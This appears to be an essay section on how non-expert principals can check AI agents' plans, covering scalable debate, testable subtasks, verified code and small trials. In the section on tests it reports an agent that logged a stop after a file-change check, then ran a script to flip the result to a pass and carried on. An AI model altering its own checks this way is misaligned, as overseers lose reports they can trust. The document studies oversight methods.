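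A plan can have the same problem without anyone being dishonest. Suppose an agent plans a town festival as 400 tasks costing £200,000 in total, while similar festivals have all cost about £500,000. The treasurer has good reason to think the plan is wrong, but each task looks reasonable, and neither she nor an AI critic can say which costs are too low or what is missing. If she rejects every plan that seems too cheap, she will also reject plans whose savings are real.

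### Winning a debate without finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different form of debate, in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A "prover" breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an "estimator" estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and indicates whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches a question that a person can judge.

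In the example of N, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, but hold that exactly one is false. These estimates are consistent and imply that the prover's conclusion is wrong. The prover can't show that any estimate is badly wrong without knowing where the factor lies. If the prover picks a claim at random, that claim is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it earns almost nothing.

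Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, keep a dishonest prover's reward low without much more computation than the prover uses. But the computation in their proof grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each breakdown. This factor is 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten, so the prover would have to divide a large problem into a few parts at a time, over many levels.

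For an honest prover to be sure of winning, two assumptions must hold. The prover must be able to answer every question that its own breakdown raises. The breakdown must also be stable, meaning that small errors about the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρε,

where a smaller ρ means a more stable breakdown. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each favourable study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4 per cent chance of being wrong.

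Many plans are much less stable because every step must work. In a plan with 20 necessary steps, ρ is 20, so a 1 per cent chance of error in each step could mean a 20 per cent chance that the plan fails. The average reward guaranteed to an honest prover is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels. With two levels, this is 1/64 when ρ is 4 but only 1/8,000 when ρ is 20. The method saves the most effort when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts, which isn't the case if every part is necessary. A plan with fallbacks, such as keeping an old service available until the new one works, is more stable and should be easier to defend.

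If the only available breakdowns are unstable, the prover loses even when its conclusion is true. This protects the judge from bad arguments but also rejects some good ones. The guarantees are mathematical results about training AI systems on many questions, and they don't show that the winner of a single debate is right. Three researchers found and corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem, then joined as co-authors of the current version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention some encouraging experiments with other forms of debate, but report no experiments with their own.

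The judge in these debates still has to answer the final question correctly. The debaters also can't supply a requirement that only the principal knows.

### Subtasks with their own tests

A principal can also ask for a plan in which every subtask has a test, and then judge the work by whether it passes. Tomašev and colleagues call this "contract-first decomposition" and would delegate a subtask only when somebody can verify the result precisely. If nobody can yet, they would split the subtask again. *DelegateEval* (2026), which builds on this idea, names automated tests and formal proofs as suitable checks. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest leaving subtasks that need human judgement to people.

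This proposal for organising delegation doesn't include an experiment on whether principals judge such plans better. It is appealing because a restaurant owner who can't write software, for example, can still check that an online order appears on the kitchen screen.

As the clinic's lost bookings show, subtasks can all pass their tests and still not achieve the goal. Errors too small to fail any test can also add up. Suppose a joiner has to fill an alcove 3,010 millimetres wide with 12 sections of shelving. The plan specifies sections 250 millimetres wide, and each passes if it is within 2 millimetres of that. The joiner makes every section 251 millimetres wide, so they all pass, but together they measure 3,012 millimetres and don't fit. Someone has to notice that the total width matters and add a test for it.

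Researchers write such tests explicitly for verified code, which comes with a computer-checkable proof that it meets a formal specification. In *P3*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) created a set of verified-code tasks from 108 real software libraries, including specifications that connect several functions. For example, one function stores a setting and another looks it up, and the specification requires the lookup to return the stored value, so examining either function alone isn't enough.

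Like an answer key, such tests need an author who knows the subject. But a principal can find weak tests without knowing exactly what is missing. Li and colleagues altered the behaviour of the original software and checked whether the specifications rejected the altered versions. Similarly, a principal could have an AI invent ways for the work to go wrong and check which ones the tests would catch. This would help only with failures the AI thinks of.

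Splitting a vague goal into testable parts can also change the goal. If a library wants its reading room to feel more welcoming, an agent might turn this into repainting the walls and buying 12 plants. Both tasks are easy to verify, but the room may feel no more welcoming. The librarian, who knows what the library wants, has to notice that the tests no longer measure whether the room feels welcoming.

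A principal who relies on test results also needs them to come from something the agent can't alter. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the main agent checks after each group of tasks whether any files have changed that shouldn't have, and is supposed to stop if so. In one case, it recorded that it had stopped, then ran a script seconds later to change the result to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the original entry survived, but the agent continued with the next group of tasks anyway.

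### Trying part of the plan

A trial lets the principal judge results instead of predicting them. In He and colleagues' experiment, many more people distrusted the currency exchange after seeing what the assistant had done than after reading its plan. Trials are most useful when the work is easy to undo. The clinic could import a few invented patients into the new booking service and try moving their appointments before transferring any real patients.

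Judging by results is especially valuable when an agent can produce many candidates. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse a judge that scores N candidates and picks the best. If the scores and the true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, then

expected quality of the chosen candidate = r × expected highest score among N candidates,

measured in standard deviations above the average. The highest of 20 scores is expected to be about 1.87 standard deviations above average. A perfect judge gains all of that, while a judge with a correlation of 0.5 gains only 0.93. A perfect judge could do about as well with three or four candidates.

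In practice, an imperfect judge can do even worse, because a search through many candidates may find ones that it overrates. Reddy M and Karmakar tested this with very short programs that had to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. When they ran 2,048 candidates and picked the best, that program gave the right output for 83 per cent of the inputs on average. When a simple model scored the programs by their appearance instead, its choices were right for only 10 per cent, which was worse than when it had 512 candidates to choose from. The model was deliberately crude, and in tests with real AI judges, a stronger judge was much more robust than a weaker one. Two of the researchers' numerical predictions also failed in a larger experiment, so the formula is only a rough guide.

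When a trial fails, the principal must still decide whether to repair a step or replace the plan. Li and colleagues' work on verified code shows how hard this can be. Suppose a program has to find the largest number in a list. One method compares the first number with the largest of the rest. Another goes through the list and remembers the largest number so far. Both give the right answer, but the second needs a more complicated proof, with a general statement that isn't apparent from the specification. An agent that chose the second method may keep trying to repair its proof when it would do better to switch methods.

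Li and colleagues' system compares outlines of the program and its proof before choosing a plan. It repairs errors that are limited to one part, and makes a new plan if repeated repairs fail or the proof turns out to need something the plan didn't include. In tests with four AI models on three sets of tasks, its success rate was 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points higher than that of the better of two simpler methods. On one difficult task, an agent that had committed to its program first wrote 6,344 lines and still failed, while the new system succeeded with 1,105.

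Even in this field, where a computer can check every proof and a failed attempt does no damage, trying a plan can be a slow way to discover that it is bad. A principal without expertise can adopt this field's rule of returning to the plan after several failed repairs. For example, a shop owner who doesn't understand what caused a payment problem might ask for a new plan after three failed attempts to fix it.

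Small trials often miss rare problems. If a fault affects one booking in 500, a trial with 50 bookings has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The clinic would need about 1,500 bookings for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. An expert who knew that the fault affected only recurring appointments could test one of those and find it immediately. An owner without that knowledge needs the larger trial and also has to recognise a bad result, which may be hard if a booking disappears without an error message.

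In some fields, a realistic trial is too expensive or dangerous. Goel and colleagues trained their model on rubrics partly because experiments are slow and costly, and because accurate simulations aren't feasible in medicine. Trying out flawed medical plans on patients would also be unethical. Engineers can test a model of a bridge, but they can't build the whole bridge just to check the plan.

Other steps are easy to carry out but impossible to undo, such as sending a confidential file or deleting the only copy of a record. The clinic can test almost everything in its plan, but not the cancellation that erases its past records. A trial would have to stop before that step, so its success could make the owner more confident in the plan without revealing the danger.
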